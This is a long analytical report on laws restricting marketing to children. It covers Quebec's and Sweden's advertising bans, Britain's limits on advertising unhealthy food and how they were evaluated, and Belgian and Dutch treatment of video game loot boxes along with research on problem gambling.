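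In 2011, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis studied the ban's effect on fast food spending, using household surveys from 1984 to 1992. They compared households with and without children, French-speaking and English-speaking households, and households in Quebec and Ontario. If the ban worked, its effect should have appeared mainly among French-speaking families with children in Quebec, who were the most likely to watch only television covered by the ban.

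In a made-up example, 35% of French-speaking Quebec households with children buy fast food in a given week, against 30% of those without children, a gap of 5 points. Among English-speaking households in Quebec, the gap is 10 points, so it is 5 points smaller among French speakers. If the French speakers' gap in Ontario is only 1 point smaller, the remaining 4 points are the estimated effect of the ban. The method removes general differences between language groups, between provinces, and between households with and without children.

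Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban made households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. If 40 households in 100 would otherwise have bought some, about 35 would do so under the ban. Campaigners quote the result, as in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In the Name of Freedom, Advertising That Targets Children Must Become Illegal*, but readers can easily mistake it for a 13% drop in the fast food children ate. The surveys recorded household spending, not what children ate, and the effect came from fewer households buying fast food, not from buyers spending less.

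Their data also begin four years after the ban, so they share Goldberg's main weakness. A habit peculiar to French-speaking families with children in Quebec, such as eating at home more often, would look like an effect of the ban. The two studies are more persuasive together because they found effects in the same direction using different products, methods and years. They make it likely that the ban modestly reduced some purchases, so it has probably worked on French-language television. Whether it has worked in shops, on packaging and on the internet is still undecided, and both studies describe a time when children had far fewer ways to see an advertisement.

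### Sweden and advertising from abroad

Goldberg could do his study only because some advertising still reached Quebec's children despite the ban. Sweden's experience shows how getting around such a ban can become a legal right. When commercial television began on Sweden's national network in 1991, the law prohibited television advertisements designed to attract the attention of children under 12. But the channel TV3 broadcast to Swedish viewers by satellite from Britain, which had no such ban.

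In 1993 the publisher De Agostini advertised a children's magazine about dinosaurs on TV3 and on TV4, a Swedish channel. Each issue came with one piece of a model dinosaur, so a child had to collect the whole series to finish the model. Sweden's Consumer Ombudsman went to court to stop the advertisements, and the Swedish court asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law allowed Sweden to do so.

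In July 1997 the court ruled that Sweden could not apply its rule on children's advertising to advertisements broadcast from another member state. Under the Television without Frontiers Directive, the country from which a channel broadcasts supervises it, and other member states must let its programmes in. The directive already contained rules to protect children from television advertising, so applying Sweden's rule to TV3 as well would have added a second layer of control, which the directive was meant to prevent.

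Sweden could still apply the rule to TV4, but national courts had to check whether it hurt foreign companies more than domestic ones. A ban on television advertising might do so because families already know the domestic brands. Sweden could also use its general law on misleading advertising against De Agostini, even over commercials on TV3, as long as it did not block the broadcasts. This law let the Ombudsman act only against misleading advertisements, though a truthful advertisement for a dinosaur magazine might still exploit a six-year-old.

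The judgment put Swedish broadcasters at a disadvantage, since they had to refuse advertising that a competitor in London could sell. Sweden tried and failed to win support for a wider European ban when it held the EU presidency in 2001. The later Audiovisual Media Services Directive still leaves supervision mainly to the country where a broadcaster is established.

Most of the advertising that crossed into Quebec was in English, which kept much of it from reaching French-speaking children. Sweden lacked this protection because TV3, a channel made for Swedes, reached Swedish children with commercials in their own language.

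## Britain's limits on advertising unhealthy food to children

Quebec and Sweden restricted advertising aimed at children whatever it was selling. Britain restricted advertisements for unhealthy food, first around children's television programmes from 2007 and then, from January 2026, on all television before 9pm and in paid advertising online. This approach depends on food advertising changing what children eat and not just which brand they ask for, which the FTC's staff could not show in 1981.

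### Acting on a modest effect

The Food Standards Agency (FSA), a government body, commissioned a review of the research from Gerard Hastings of Strathclyde University and published it in September 2003. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Sweet warning* (2003), it found that children who saw an extra 25 minutes of food advertising a week ate an extra snack. An expert panel accepted that advertising affected the types of food children ate as well as their choice of brand, as Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, later noted. The Advertising Association, a trade body, had commissioned its own studies, and these reached different conclusions, according to the paper *Does the UK promotion of food and drink to children contribute to their obesity?*

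In December 2003 the culture secretary, Tessa Jowell, asked Ofcom to consider stricter rules. Ofcom commissioned another survey of the research, which the media scholar Sonia Livingstone updated in 2006. She concluded that television advertising had a modest direct effect on the food preferences of children aged 2 to 11, and on their choices in experiments. Ofcom's *Television Advertising of Food and Drink Products to Children* (2007) cites some estimates that the effect accounts for about 2% of the variation in food choice or obesity. That is a correlation of about 0.14. If half of all children saw a lot of advertising and half became overweight, 57% of the heavy viewers would be overweight, against 43% of the others. Surveys also linked heavy television viewing to weight, but could not separate the effect of the advertisements from that of snacking while watching or sitting still.

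Ofcom thought a small effect could make an appreciable difference to the number of obese children, because nearly all children watch television. It estimated that its rules would cost broadcasters between £17.4 million and £26.5 million a year. The health benefits were estimated at £21 million to £405 million a year, depending on how officials valued a longer or healthier life, and on the assumption that children would keep their better diets as adults. Ofcom said the benefits exceeded the costs with either method of valuation. The lowest benefit estimate was in fact below the highest cost estimate, though Ofcom had reasons to think its lower benefit figures were too low.

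Most of the research covered younger children, and advertisers argued that teenagers understand that advertisements are meant to sell. Ofcom agreed that they generally do, but did not think this protected them enough. In the absence of evidence to the contrary, it took the "precautionary view" that advertising had a modest effect on them too, and extended its aim from children under 10 to children under 16. It added that companies targeting older children clearly believed the advertisements worked. Quebec had objected to selling to children who cannot recognise a sales pitch, but Ofcom's argument also applied to teenagers who can.

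Ofcom based its case on evidence of a "modest effect", but the industry's Food Advertising Unit complained that Ofcom had ignored evidence that the effect was only modest (The Drum, 2006). The two sides roughly agreed about the size of the effect but disagreed about whether it justified a rule, so further research on its size might not have settled the argument.

### How the 2007 rules worked

The FTC had failed to find an agreed measure of how much a food damages teeth, but the FSA had a measure of unhealthy food ready before Ofcom wrote its rules. Under its nutrient profiling model, a food gets up to 10 bad points each for the energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium in 100 grams. It also gets up to 5 good points each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts, which are subtracted from the bad points, although protein may not count if the food has many bad points. A food that scores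 4 or more, or a drink that scores 1 or more, counts as high in fat, salt or sugar. A cereal with 9 bad points and 6 good ones scores 3, so the restrictions don't apply to it, but they would if it had one more point for sugar.

Companies could not advertise these foods in or around programmes made for children, or programmes "of particular appeal" to them. Ofcom defined the second group using an index that compared children's share of a programme's audience with their share of the population. The index was 100 when the two shares were equal. The restrictions applied above 120, when children's share of the audience was more than 20% higher than their share of the population.

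If children aged 4 to 15 are 15% of the population, for example, the limit is 18% of the audience. Like the audience thresholds that the FTC's staff had considered, the index missed popular family programmes. Ofcom accepted this to keep the restrictions out of adults' viewing time, and acknowledged in its impact assessment that the index did not identify the programmes with the largest child audiences.

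Ofcom considered a ban on these advertisements before 9pm and rejected it as too intrusive for adults. In a survey it cited in *Television advertising of food and drink products to children*, 48% of people supported such a ban and 57% supported one limited to children's airtime.

From April 2007, the rules covered programmes made for children and those appealing to ages 4 to 9. From January 2008, they also covered programmes appealing to ages 10 to 15. Children's channels had to phase out advertisements for unhealthy food by January 2009. Separate rules on content stopped companies from using celebrities, free gifts, health claims or characters licensed from films and television to sell unhealthy food to primary school children. Companies could still use their own characters, such as Tony the Tiger.

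### Two measurements of children's exposure

Ofcom reported in its final review, published in July 2010, that children saw 37% fewer advertisements for unhealthy food in 2009 than in 2005, close to the 41% it had predicted. The fall was 52% among children aged 4 to 9, according to FoodNavigator's *Children seeing fewer 'high fat' food adverts, says UK watchdog* (2010), and 22% among those aged 10 to 15, according to Just Food. Ofcom saw no need to tighten the rules, but campaigners did because much of the remaining advertising that children saw ran between 6pm and 9pm, according to the Children's Food Campaign's *Ofcom junk food ad review*.

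Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, found no fall at all. The two evaluations differed in most of their methods:

| | Ofcom | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | All of 2005 and all of 2009 | One week in October 2006 and one in July 2009 |
| Measure | Number of advertisements for unhealthy food that children saw | Share of children's advertising viewing time taken up by unhealthy food |
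| Unhealthy food before the rules | Whole categories of product | Individual products, with estimates for about half of the advertisements |
| Result | 37% fall | Rise from 6.1% to 7.0%, reported as no significant change |

By Ofcom's own count, children saw slightly more advertising in 2007–08 than in 2005, so a drop in total advertising does not explain the gap. Without such a drop, the number of unhealthy advertisements could not fall while their share stayed level.

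The way Ofcom measured the baseline explains much more. Nobody had scored products in 2005, so Ofcom counted every advertisement in mostly unhealthy categories as unhealthy, which came to 83% of the food advertisements children saw. By 2007–08 it could judge individual products, and the figure was 64%. Its interim review, *Changes in the nature and balance of television food advertising to children* (2008), reported a 34% fall in the unhealthy food advertising children saw between those two periods.

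For every 100 food advertisements that children saw in 2005, Ofcom counted 83 as unhealthy. Its percentages imply that the 100 had fallen to about 86 by 2007–08, of which it counted 55 (64%) as unhealthy. The drop from 83 to 55 is the 34% fall. If 64% had been the right share in 2005 as well, unhealthy advertisements would have fallen from 64 to 55, or 14%.

Ofcom calculated a fall of 18% when it used the old method for both periods. It preferred the 34% figure because the old method overstated unhealthy advertising in 2007–08. But the old method probably overstated it in 2005 too, so using a different method only for 2007–08 would make the fall look larger than it was. Ofcom's choice is partly defensible, because some companies may have switched to advertising healthier products within the same category.

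Adams and colleagues used the FSA's scores for both weeks and found that unhealthy products accounted for 43% of children's viewing of food advertisements in October 2006 and 56% in July 2009. The later figure is fairly close to Ofcom's 64%, but the earlier one is about half of Ofcom's 83%, so most of the disagreement is about how much unhealthy food companies were advertising before the rules began.

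The study by Adams and colleagues also has weaknesses. A single week can reflect one large campaign, and companies advertise different things in July and October. The researchers collected most of the nutritional data in 2009, so they may have missed products that were less healthy in 2006. Food advertising in children's airtime had been declining since 2003, so a baseline of October 2006 leaves out the earlier part of that decline. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 1.05 for the change in children's exposure, but its published viewing figures give about 1.15. It does not explain the difference, though neither ratio indicates a fall in exposure.

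*Reducing the volume, exposure and negative impacts of advertising*, a systematic review by Chambers, Freeman and colleagues (2015), credited Ofcom with using data for full years but criticised it for not running statistical tests, though such tests would not have corrected the baseline.

Both evaluations covered advertising at all hours, and both suggest why the rules achieved less than near-perfect compliance would imply. Adams and colleagues examined 68,545 person-minutes of children's viewing to which the restrictions applied. Only 8 were for unhealthy food, all from one showing of one advertisement. But children did just over half of their viewing in adult airtime, where companies could still advertise unhealthy food. By 2007–08, according to Ofcom, children saw 63% less unhealthy food advertising in children's airtime but 7% more in adult airtime on digital channels. Ofcom had calculated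 that removing the remaining advertisements from children's channels in 2009 would cut the total children saw by a further 11 percentage points if none moved elsewhere, but the reported fall only grew from 34% to 37%.

Children probably saw less of this advertising on television after 2007, but the fall was probably well short of 37%, and the rules caused only part of it. Exposure continued to fall later as children left television for other media. Stephen Gibson, who led Ofcom's impact assessment, acknowledged this shift when he defended the rules in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did industry unduly influence Ofcom's decision on restricting TV advertising*. He wrote that the average child saw 9.1 minutes of these advertisements a week in 2005 and 2.7 minutes in 2017, a fall of 70%. Neither evaluation measured what children ate.

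### The 9pm rule and its delays

By the time ministers reconsidered the 2007 rules, there was better evidence about the advertising the rules didn't cover. The UK government's *Equality assessment* reported that in one month 47.6% of food advertisements on four large channels were for unhealthy products, rising to nearly 60% between 6pm and 9pm, when most children were watching. Spending on online food advertising rose by 450% between 2010 and 2017, but in 2017 children still seemed to see unhealthy food advertisements more often on television (about 3.6 billion times) than online (about 0.7 billion times).

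In 2021 the UK government decided to ban advertisements for unhealthy food on television before 9pm and in paid online advertising at any hour, starting at the end of 2022. Parliament passed the law in 2022, but successive governments postponed the start, eventually to October 1, 2025. In May 2025 a minister told Parliament that the legal start would move again, to January 5, 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This last delay came from a dispute over brand advertising. Companies wanted assurance that they could still advertise a brand without showing an unhealthy product, and ministers decided to write an explicit exemption into the law. Advertisers and broadcasters promised to follow the restrictions from October anyway. A House of Lords committee considered that promise unenforceable, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *HFSS promotion, placement and advertising* (2026).

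The law covers a product only if it belongs to a listed category and fails the FSA's scoring model. The advertisement must also make the product "identifiable" for the ban to apply, according to RPC's *CAP publishes final guidance on "less healthy" food and drink* (2026). A company may still advertise its brand, and may show any product on its own website or in unpaid social media posts. Radio and billboards fall outside the ban, according to *'Less Healthy' Food (LHF) ad restrictions come into effect* by ISBA, the advertisers' trade body. The 2007 rules still apply.

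In the UK Parliament's *Less Healthy Food and Drink*, ministers said the law would remove "up to 7.2 billion calories" a year from children's diets. By March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Why we are taking action on less healthy food and drink* (2026) had dropped the "up to" and described the saving as already happening. Divided among roughly 14 million people under 18, the total is less than one and a half calories each a day, or about 500 a year, the equivalent of about two chocolate bars. This average is less informative than the effect on children who see many advertisements, but it makes the saving look much smaller than the total does.

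In its 2021 impact assessment, the government based its estimate of the benefits on laboratory studies of how much children eat immediately after seeing advertisements. Those studies provide causal evidence about the next snack but weaker evidence about a year's diet, because a child who eats more biscuits in the afternoon may eat less at dinner. The benefits also depend on how much advertising moves elsewhere. In *Introducing a 2100-0530 watershed on TV advertising*, an earlier assessment of a ban on television alone, the government expected other media to gain £1.6 billion in revenue.

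Campaigners mostly object that the law does too little. Bite Back, in *What are HFSS Advertising Rules?*, accuses the food and advertising industries of spending years delaying and weakening it. The innovation charity Nesta, in *Mind the gaps*, criticises the exemptions for advertising brands and whole product ranges, and the omission of outdoor advertising. That omission is hard to defend on health grounds, because nothing in the evidence suggests that adverts for unhealthy food are less tempting on a billboard than on a phone.

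### The first year

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the rules day to day under Ofcom, published six rulings in July 2026. West (2026), in *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley's under new HFSS rules*, reported that it had banned advertisements by the confectioner Mars and the fried chicken chain Morley's. In the Mars case, the ASA ruled that an M&M's character breached the restrictions, according to Bhowmik (2026) in *M&M's character infringes UK food advert rules*. The case tested the brand exemption because the character is itself a sweet, so it is difficult to show the mascot without showing the product.

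Later that month the ASA banned advertisements by the pizza chain Domino's (Restaurant Online, *Domino's adverts banned under new HFSS advertising rules*, 2026). In November it banned advertisements by the chocolate makers Lindt and Tony's Chocolonely (Bhowmik, *Lindt, Tony's Chocolonely fall foul of UK ad rules*, 2026). On December 2, Bhowmik's *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (2026) reported another ruling against Mars.

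The rulings show that the ASA is enforcing the law and reading the brand exemption fairly narrowly, but they do not establish a compliance rate. It is too early to compare a full year's spending on billboards, radio and brand advertising with the year before, so how much advertising has moved to them is still unknown.

The scoring model may be a bigger gap in the law than the brand exemption. The law uses the version from 2004–05, although the government published an updated one in January 2026 that reflects newer advice on sugar and fibre. The Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) examined advertisements shown before 9pm during the final of the family talent show *Britain's Got Talent*. Of seven identifiable products that were in the law's categories and passed the old model, six would fail the new one, including burgers and crisps. The alliance campaigns for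 stricter rules, and one programme is a tiny sample. The government has consulted on adopting the new model, but by October it had not published a response and had exceeded the 12 weeks its own guidance recommends.

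## Belgium and the Netherlands: loot boxes as illegal gambling

Britain's 9pm limit on food advertising came more than twenty years after a review of the research. Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, took about five months to declare paid loot boxes illegal, because it relied on a gambling law already in force. The Dutch regulator did much the same that year. Companies have widely ignored the Belgian ban, and a court rejected the Dutch regulator's interpretation in 2022.

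### What a loot box costs

A loot box may contain a character, a weapon, a costume or a footballer for a virtual team, and the player doesn't find out which until opening it. Players can earn some boxes by playing, but the dispute is about paid ones. A paid spin of a wheel with random prizes also counts as a loot box.

Peter Naessens of the Gaming Commission's secretariat recorded loot box prices in 2018. In FIFA 18, a football game by Electronic Arts (EA), packs of footballers cost between 100 and 700 points, and 100 points cost about €0.99. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game by Valve, a box cost about €0.03 and the single-use key needed to open it cost about €2.10, so each opening cost about €2.13.

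Suppose that a box at this price has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. Players who keep buying until they get it will open 100 boxes on average and spend €213. Half of them will have it by the 69th box, for €147 or less, but about 37% (0.99^100) will still lack it after 100 boxes, and about 5% will still lack it after 300 boxes and €639. Unless the game guarantees the item after a certain number of tries, a player who has opened 100 boxes without getting it still has only a 1% chance with the next one.

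Few players would pay €213 for a virtual costume, but many will pay €2.13 for a chance of one. Copying the costume costs the publisher almost nothing, so most of the money is profit. According to *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018), such purchases sometimes bring in more than sales of the game itself. Naessens also described how publishers encourage players to buy more boxes by offering some items only during short events such as Halloween, giving discounts for buying in bulk, and opening the boxes with animations like those of a slot machine. In Blizzard's shooting game Overwatch, a player who wanted every item would have had to open between 1,300 and 1,600 boxes, or play for about 1,250 hours to earn them free.

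### How Belgium applied its gambling law

In November 2017 EA planned to release Star Wars Battlefront II with paid loot boxes that gave buyers an advantage over other players. Players protested, and EA removed them shortly before the launch because of the protests. Belgian journalists asked whether loot boxes were gambling, and in April 2018 the Gaming Commission published Naessens's analysis of four games. He applied the Gaming and Betting Act of 1999, which defines a game of chance by four elements: a game, a wager, a win or loss, and chance.

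Naessens thought opening a box was a game in itself. The player has to do something, such as press a button to stop a spinning wheel, and plays against the company that made the game.

A wager can be anything of value. Naessens did not count the price of the game, online subscriptions, or currency that players could only earn by playing as wagers. He did count currency that players bought, so FIFA points were a wager even though nobody paid for a pack directly in euros.

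The Act covers a win "of any kind". A costume that changes only a character's appearance counts as a win, even if the player can't turn it back into money, because players value it and publishers promote some costumes as rare. Losing the stake is also enough, even without a win. Publishers had argued that the items were worthless, and Naessens answered that, if so, the player lost the whole stake.

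Belgian law once defined a game of chance as one in which chance was the main factor, but under the 1999 Act it can be a secondary one. Publishers therefore could not avoid the Act by showing that their games depended mostly on skill. Naessens suspected that some publishers might use data about a player to decide what a box contained. He argued that the contents would still be a matter of chance for the player, who could not predict them.

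Overwatch, FIFA 18 and Counter-Strike met all four tests, but Battlefront II did not, because EA had removed the wager. Naessens warned that companies risked fines of up to €800,000 and their managers up to five years in prison, with double penalties if the victim was under 18. He recommended prosecution but also suggested special permits for games of chance in video games, published odds and a limit on spending. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Belgian Gaming Commission recommends criminal prosecution over illegal loot boxes*, the justice minister was meeting the industry to look for an alternative.

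None of the four elements concerns addiction, overspending or harm to children, so the commission did not have to show that loot boxes caused any of these harms. Legislators had already decided in 1999 that gambling needed strict control. This helped the commission, because research on loot boxes and problem gambling had barely begun. Naessens predicted growing harm to "players, families and society" but gave no measurements of it. The FCC also avoided the question of effects in its 1974 policy on subliminal messages, but it relied on its own judgement that hidden messages deceive people, while the Gaming Commission relied on legislators' judgement about casinos, slot machines and betting.

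But such a broad definition covers much that nobody regards as dangerous. According to *Heavy spenders in digital games*, the industry has compared loot boxes to Kinder Surprise, the chocolate eggs with an unknown toy inside. The comparison is weak as a claim about harm, since hardly anyone buys the eggs in large numbers in one evening. It is stronger as a legal objection, because if pressing a button to open a box counts as a game, it is not obvious why unwrapping an egg doesn't.

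Several large companies changed their games without waiting for a prosecution. MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among those that stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, and says Activision Blizzard kept one game off the Belgian market. Tom Wijman, a consultant at the market research company Newzoo, had told Verdict that publishers were unlikely to worry much, because they could switch off the boxes for Belgian and Dutch accounts and both markets were small.

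### Xiao's check of 100 games

Four years later Leon Xiao, a legal researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, checked whether the ban had worked. Reviewers accepted his hypotheses and methods in April 2022, before he had collected any data, so he could not adjust his questions to suit the results. He searched the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium for anything with random contents that players could buy, directly or indirectly, with real money.

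In Xiao's published study, *Breaking Ban*, 82.0% of the games still made money from loot boxes, as did 80.2% of those rated suitable from age 12. Companies could not have sold them legally under a licence, because Belgian law offers none for loot boxes (Xiao and Denoo, 2023, *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?*). Adults in Belgium can therefore gamble in a licensed casino but cannot legally buy a loot box.

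The 82% depends partly on what counts as a loot box. Xiao included simulated casino games, in which players buy virtual chips that they can never cash in. The commission confirmed to him that these are also illegal without a licence. The sample seems to have included 15 of them, and if all 15 were among the 82, only 67 of the 100 games sold loot boxes in the ordinary sense. Karhulahti, who oversaw the peer review, also questioned some difficult cases in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* (2022). In Wild Rift, for example, a player apparently had to buy a pass and then play to earn the energy that opened the boxes. Reclassifying these games would lower the figure, but not enough to suggest that companies were obeying the law.

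The sample is a more serious limitation if readers take 82% as a figure for all video games. The sample left out console and computer games, including two the commission had named, FIFA and Counter-Strike. Games that sell loot boxes are also more likely to appear on lists of top-earning games, and when a law-abiding company withdraws a game, one from a less scrupulous company may take its place. The ban probably helped FIFA players more than it helped people who played on their phones.

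Xiao also tested how easily a player could get around the ban. Two games, Governor of Poker 3 and Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle, blocked purchases from Belgium by checking the player's internet address. He got past this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a phone appear to be in another country. At Brussels airport, one block failed even without a VPN. He could also buy loot boxes from the British versions of games while in Belgium.

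Some companies acted after the study appeared at the end of July 2022. *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) reports that the mobile game Empires & Puzzles stopped Belgian purchases on August 25 and that the children's gaming platform Roblox took action on September 13. Konami apologised to Belgian players of its football game eFootball for mistakenly selling them loot boxes.

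The justice minister, Vincent Van Quickenborne, accepted Xiao's findings. He said that the commission lacked the money to enforce the ban and that it was hard to monitor more than a million games on Apple's App Store alone.

### Whether anyone could have enforced the ban

Xiao concluded that eliminating loot boxes from a country may not be practical, and advised other governments against a blanket ban. He argued that an unenforced ban gives parents a false sense of security and rewards companies that break the law. Even an enforced ban would not stop determined players, who are likely to be the biggest spenders and the most vulnerable.

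A survey of Dutch-speaking Belgian pupils aged 11 to 18 gives some support to this last point. Denoo, Dupont and colleagues (2023), in *Counterplay*, asked those who had opened or bought a loot box in the past year how they managed it despite the ban. Of the 453 who answered, 124 described ways around the ban or said they used them. These pupils reported more signs of gaming disorder and riskier use of loot boxes than the others. The 124 were 13.3% of the 931 pupils asked, but some may have known a method without using it. They could also learn from the question's wording that ways around the ban existed. Most of the others didn't need a workaround, because so many games still sold loot boxes openly.

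Xiao's reviewers thought he had gone too far. One objected that companies could detect disguised internet addresses, so a better block might work. The same reviewer criticised him for weighing many players' reduced enjoyment against the protection of a few, arguing that a ban may be worthwhile if it mildly annoys 99 people but saves one from crippling debt. In *Belgian players being screwed over*, a post on EA's forum, a Belgian player called Voetieee complained that a VPN had stopped working for some purchases in one of the company's games. One post is weak evidence, but it fits the reviewer's view that companies can make a block harder to evade.

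Karhulahti compared the ban to a 2003 Finnish law that requires cyclists to wear helmets. Officials said they would not fine anyone, yet helmet use rose from 35% to 60% over the years, though he did not claim that the law caused the rise. The comparison favours the ban too much, because a helmet protects the cyclist who wears it, while a company that stops selling loot boxes loses income to competitors that keep selling them.

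The evidence fits the reviewers' view better than Xiao's. Big publishers gave up Belgian sales when threatened, and others did so within weeks of bad publicity, so companies respond when they think somebody is watching. The commission never tried sustained enforcement, so its failure cannot show that enforcement is impossible. Xiao is right that some players will always get through, but the same is true of the ban on unlicensed online casinos, and few people think that is a reason to legalise them.

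The commission has moved closer to Xiao's position. In September 2022 it suggested that licensing loot boxes under certain conditions might protect players better than a general ban. In December 2024 it admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable, according to a page on Xiao's website, *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. The law has not changed, so the commission is still responsible for enforcing a ban it no longer wants. Judged by the four questions this history applies to each rule, the ban has misfired. None of these studies measured whether Belgians spend less on loot boxes because of it.

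### The case against Apple

A Belgian court first endorsed the commission's interpretation on January 16, 2025. The player who brought the case, Mr LS, had a gambling problem and had spent tens of thousands of euros over ten months on loot boxes in the mobile game Top War. He sued Apple, whose App Store had offered the game, but not its Chinese developer. He claimed €67,813.03 in damages, plus a provisional €20,000, according to RPC's *CJEU considering liability of App Store providers for unlawful loot boxes*.

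The Enterprise Court of Antwerp held that the game was an illegal game of chance and that Apple had broken Belgian law by offering and promoting it. The judges cited Xiao's legal analysis and his findings on the App Store. They still had to decide whether Apple owed damages, because EU law protects companies that merely host other people's content. They asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other questions, whether that protection applies to gambling. Apple and Mr LS then settled, so the Court of Justice never answered.

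An answer would have mattered beyond this case. A small regulator cannot inspect a million games, but Apple and Google decide which ones appear in their stores and take a share of the sales. If they were liable for illegal loot boxes, they would have a reason to check the games themselves. If the court had ruled for Apple, Belgium could have pursued only the developers, many of them far away.

Companies are meanwhile buying advertisements to attract Belgian players. In October 2026, *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2026) reported a search of Meta's public ad archive for 372 games known to sell loot boxes or simulate casinos. It found that 174 had advertised in the Netherlands, where no such ban applied, and 172 in Belgium. Only four had advertised in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, so the ban had almost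 no effect on where companies advertised.

The researchers collected 1,574 of the Belgian advertisements, which together reached 4.5 million accounts, though people who saw several advertisements were counted several times. A few games may also have removed their loot boxes by then. Xiao and colleagues argue that advertising any game with illegal loot boxes is a crime, even if the advertisement shows only the story or the scenery, but they cite no court ruling that says so. They now blame the ban's failure largely on a lack of money for enforcement, which they want app stores and social media companies to pay for.

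### The Dutch regulator and Electronic Arts

The Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, studied ten games in 2018 and found that four broke the law. Chance determined what their loot boxes contained, and players could trade the prizes outside the game, which gave the prizes a market value. Dutch law was narrower than Belgian law, since Naessens considered it irrelevant whether prizes could be sold. The Kansspelautoriteit gave publishers until June 20 to comply. According to PC Gamer's *Electronic Arts gets $11M loot box fine overturned*, the publishers of three of the four games agreed to change them, but EA refused.

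On October 15, 2019, the Kansspelautoriteit (2019) ordered EA to stop offering packs in FIFA 19 without a gambling licence. The penalty was conditional, though newspapers usually describe it as a €10 million fine. EA would owe €250,000 for each week the packs stayed in the game, up to €5 million for each of two EA companies.

The district court in The Hague upheld the order in 2020. It reasoned that players could open packs separately from football matches, so the packs were a separate game that depended entirely on chance. EA appealed to the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, which annulled the penalty on March 9, 2022.

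The Council of State disagreed that the packs should be assessed as a separate game. Players open them in FIFA's Ultimate Team mode, where they build a team and play matches with it. The judges held that opening a pack at a different moment from a match does not make it a separate game. They noted that players earn most packs by playing and use the footballers in matches. They concluded that the packs added an element of chance to a larger game of skill, so EA needed no licence. The judges also gave little weight to the black market, because people there mostly sold whole accounts instead of single packs or footballers, according to Mein-MMO's *FIFA 22*.

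The same argument would probably not have worked for EA in Belgium, where adding even a secondary element of chance to a game of skill is enough to make it gambling. The same packs became lawful in the Netherlands but stayed illegal in Belgium because the two countries' laws, written long before loot boxes were sold, defined gambling differently.

The judgment did not make every loot box legal. Bird & Bird's *FIFA 22 loot boxes no longer regarded as gambling in the Netherlands* notes that boxes do not automatically count as games of chance, and that the judges set out steps for assessing them. A box that players open for its own sake and whose prizes sell easily for cash might still be illegal. But the regulator's 2018 interpretation had lapsed. Three publishers had changed their games to comply with it, while EA, which had refused to do so, ended up paying nothing.

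Video Games Europe welcomed the ruling in its *Statement on the Dutch Council of State's decision* (2022), saying that most European gambling regulators already agreed that a loot box is not gambling if players can use its contents only within the game and cannot cash out. But on June 30, 2022, members of six parties in the lower house of the Dutch parliament called for stricter rules and a possible ban, according to Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022). By 2026 the Netherlands was planning a ban modelled on Belgium's ban, which more than 80% of the top-earning games had ignored.

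## Loot boxes: published odds, industry rules and the EU proposal

The Belgian Gaming Commission declared paid loot boxes illegal without having to show that they harmed anyone. Other governments chose lighter rules. China and South Korea made companies publish the odds, and Britain asked the games industry to write its own rules. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed banning the sale of loot boxes to anyone under 18. Research on harm started too late to guide the earliest of these decisions. The first large survey appeared in November 2018, seven months after the Belgian announcement.

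### The link with problem gambling

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reports that survey, which asked 7,422 players about their spending and signs of gambling problems. Players with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The link was measured with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with differences in another. It was 0.054 for loot boxes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, but only 0.004 for other in-game purchases, where players know what they are buying. If people with gambling problems spent more on everything in a game, the two figures should have been closer.

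The participants knew they were volunteering for a study about loot boxes, so people who worried about their own spending may have been keener to answer. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 players who had not volunteered for a loot box study and did not know the survey's aims. The link was almost the same, at 0.051. Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found a link more than twice as strong, at 0.120.

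Two teams pooled the early studies in 2021. Garea and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, and Spicer and colleagues found 0.27, so spending accounts for about 7% of the variation in gambling problems. According to *Beyond loot boxes*, researchers on media effects often treat an effect that explains more than 4% of the variation (η² above 0.04) as potentially "clinically significant". The loot box link passes that threshold, but its size doesn't show what causes it.

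The association is less well established outside Western countries. Xiao and colleagues did not find it in a Chinese survey of 879 players, published in 2022, but only 87 of the players gambled, so the survey could easily have missed a link of the usual size.

The Western studies have weaknesses too. The 2022 review *Loot box engagement* found that all the studies it covered had questioned people only once, and that some samples contained too many adults and too many people with gambling problems. Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, used a more representative sample, weighting the answers of 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 to match Great Britain by age, sex and region. The odds of having a gambling problem were about 11 times as high among loot box buyers as among other young people. After the researchers allowed for impulsivity, other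 gambling and social background, the odds were still a little over 4 times as high. The shared causes they measured therefore explain much of the association, but not all of it.

Most loot box buyers would not have a gambling problem even if their odds of having one were 11 times those of non-buyers. For example, if a fifth of young adults buy loot boxes and 4% of all young adults have a gambling problem, about 14% of buyers and 1.5% of non-buyers would have one.

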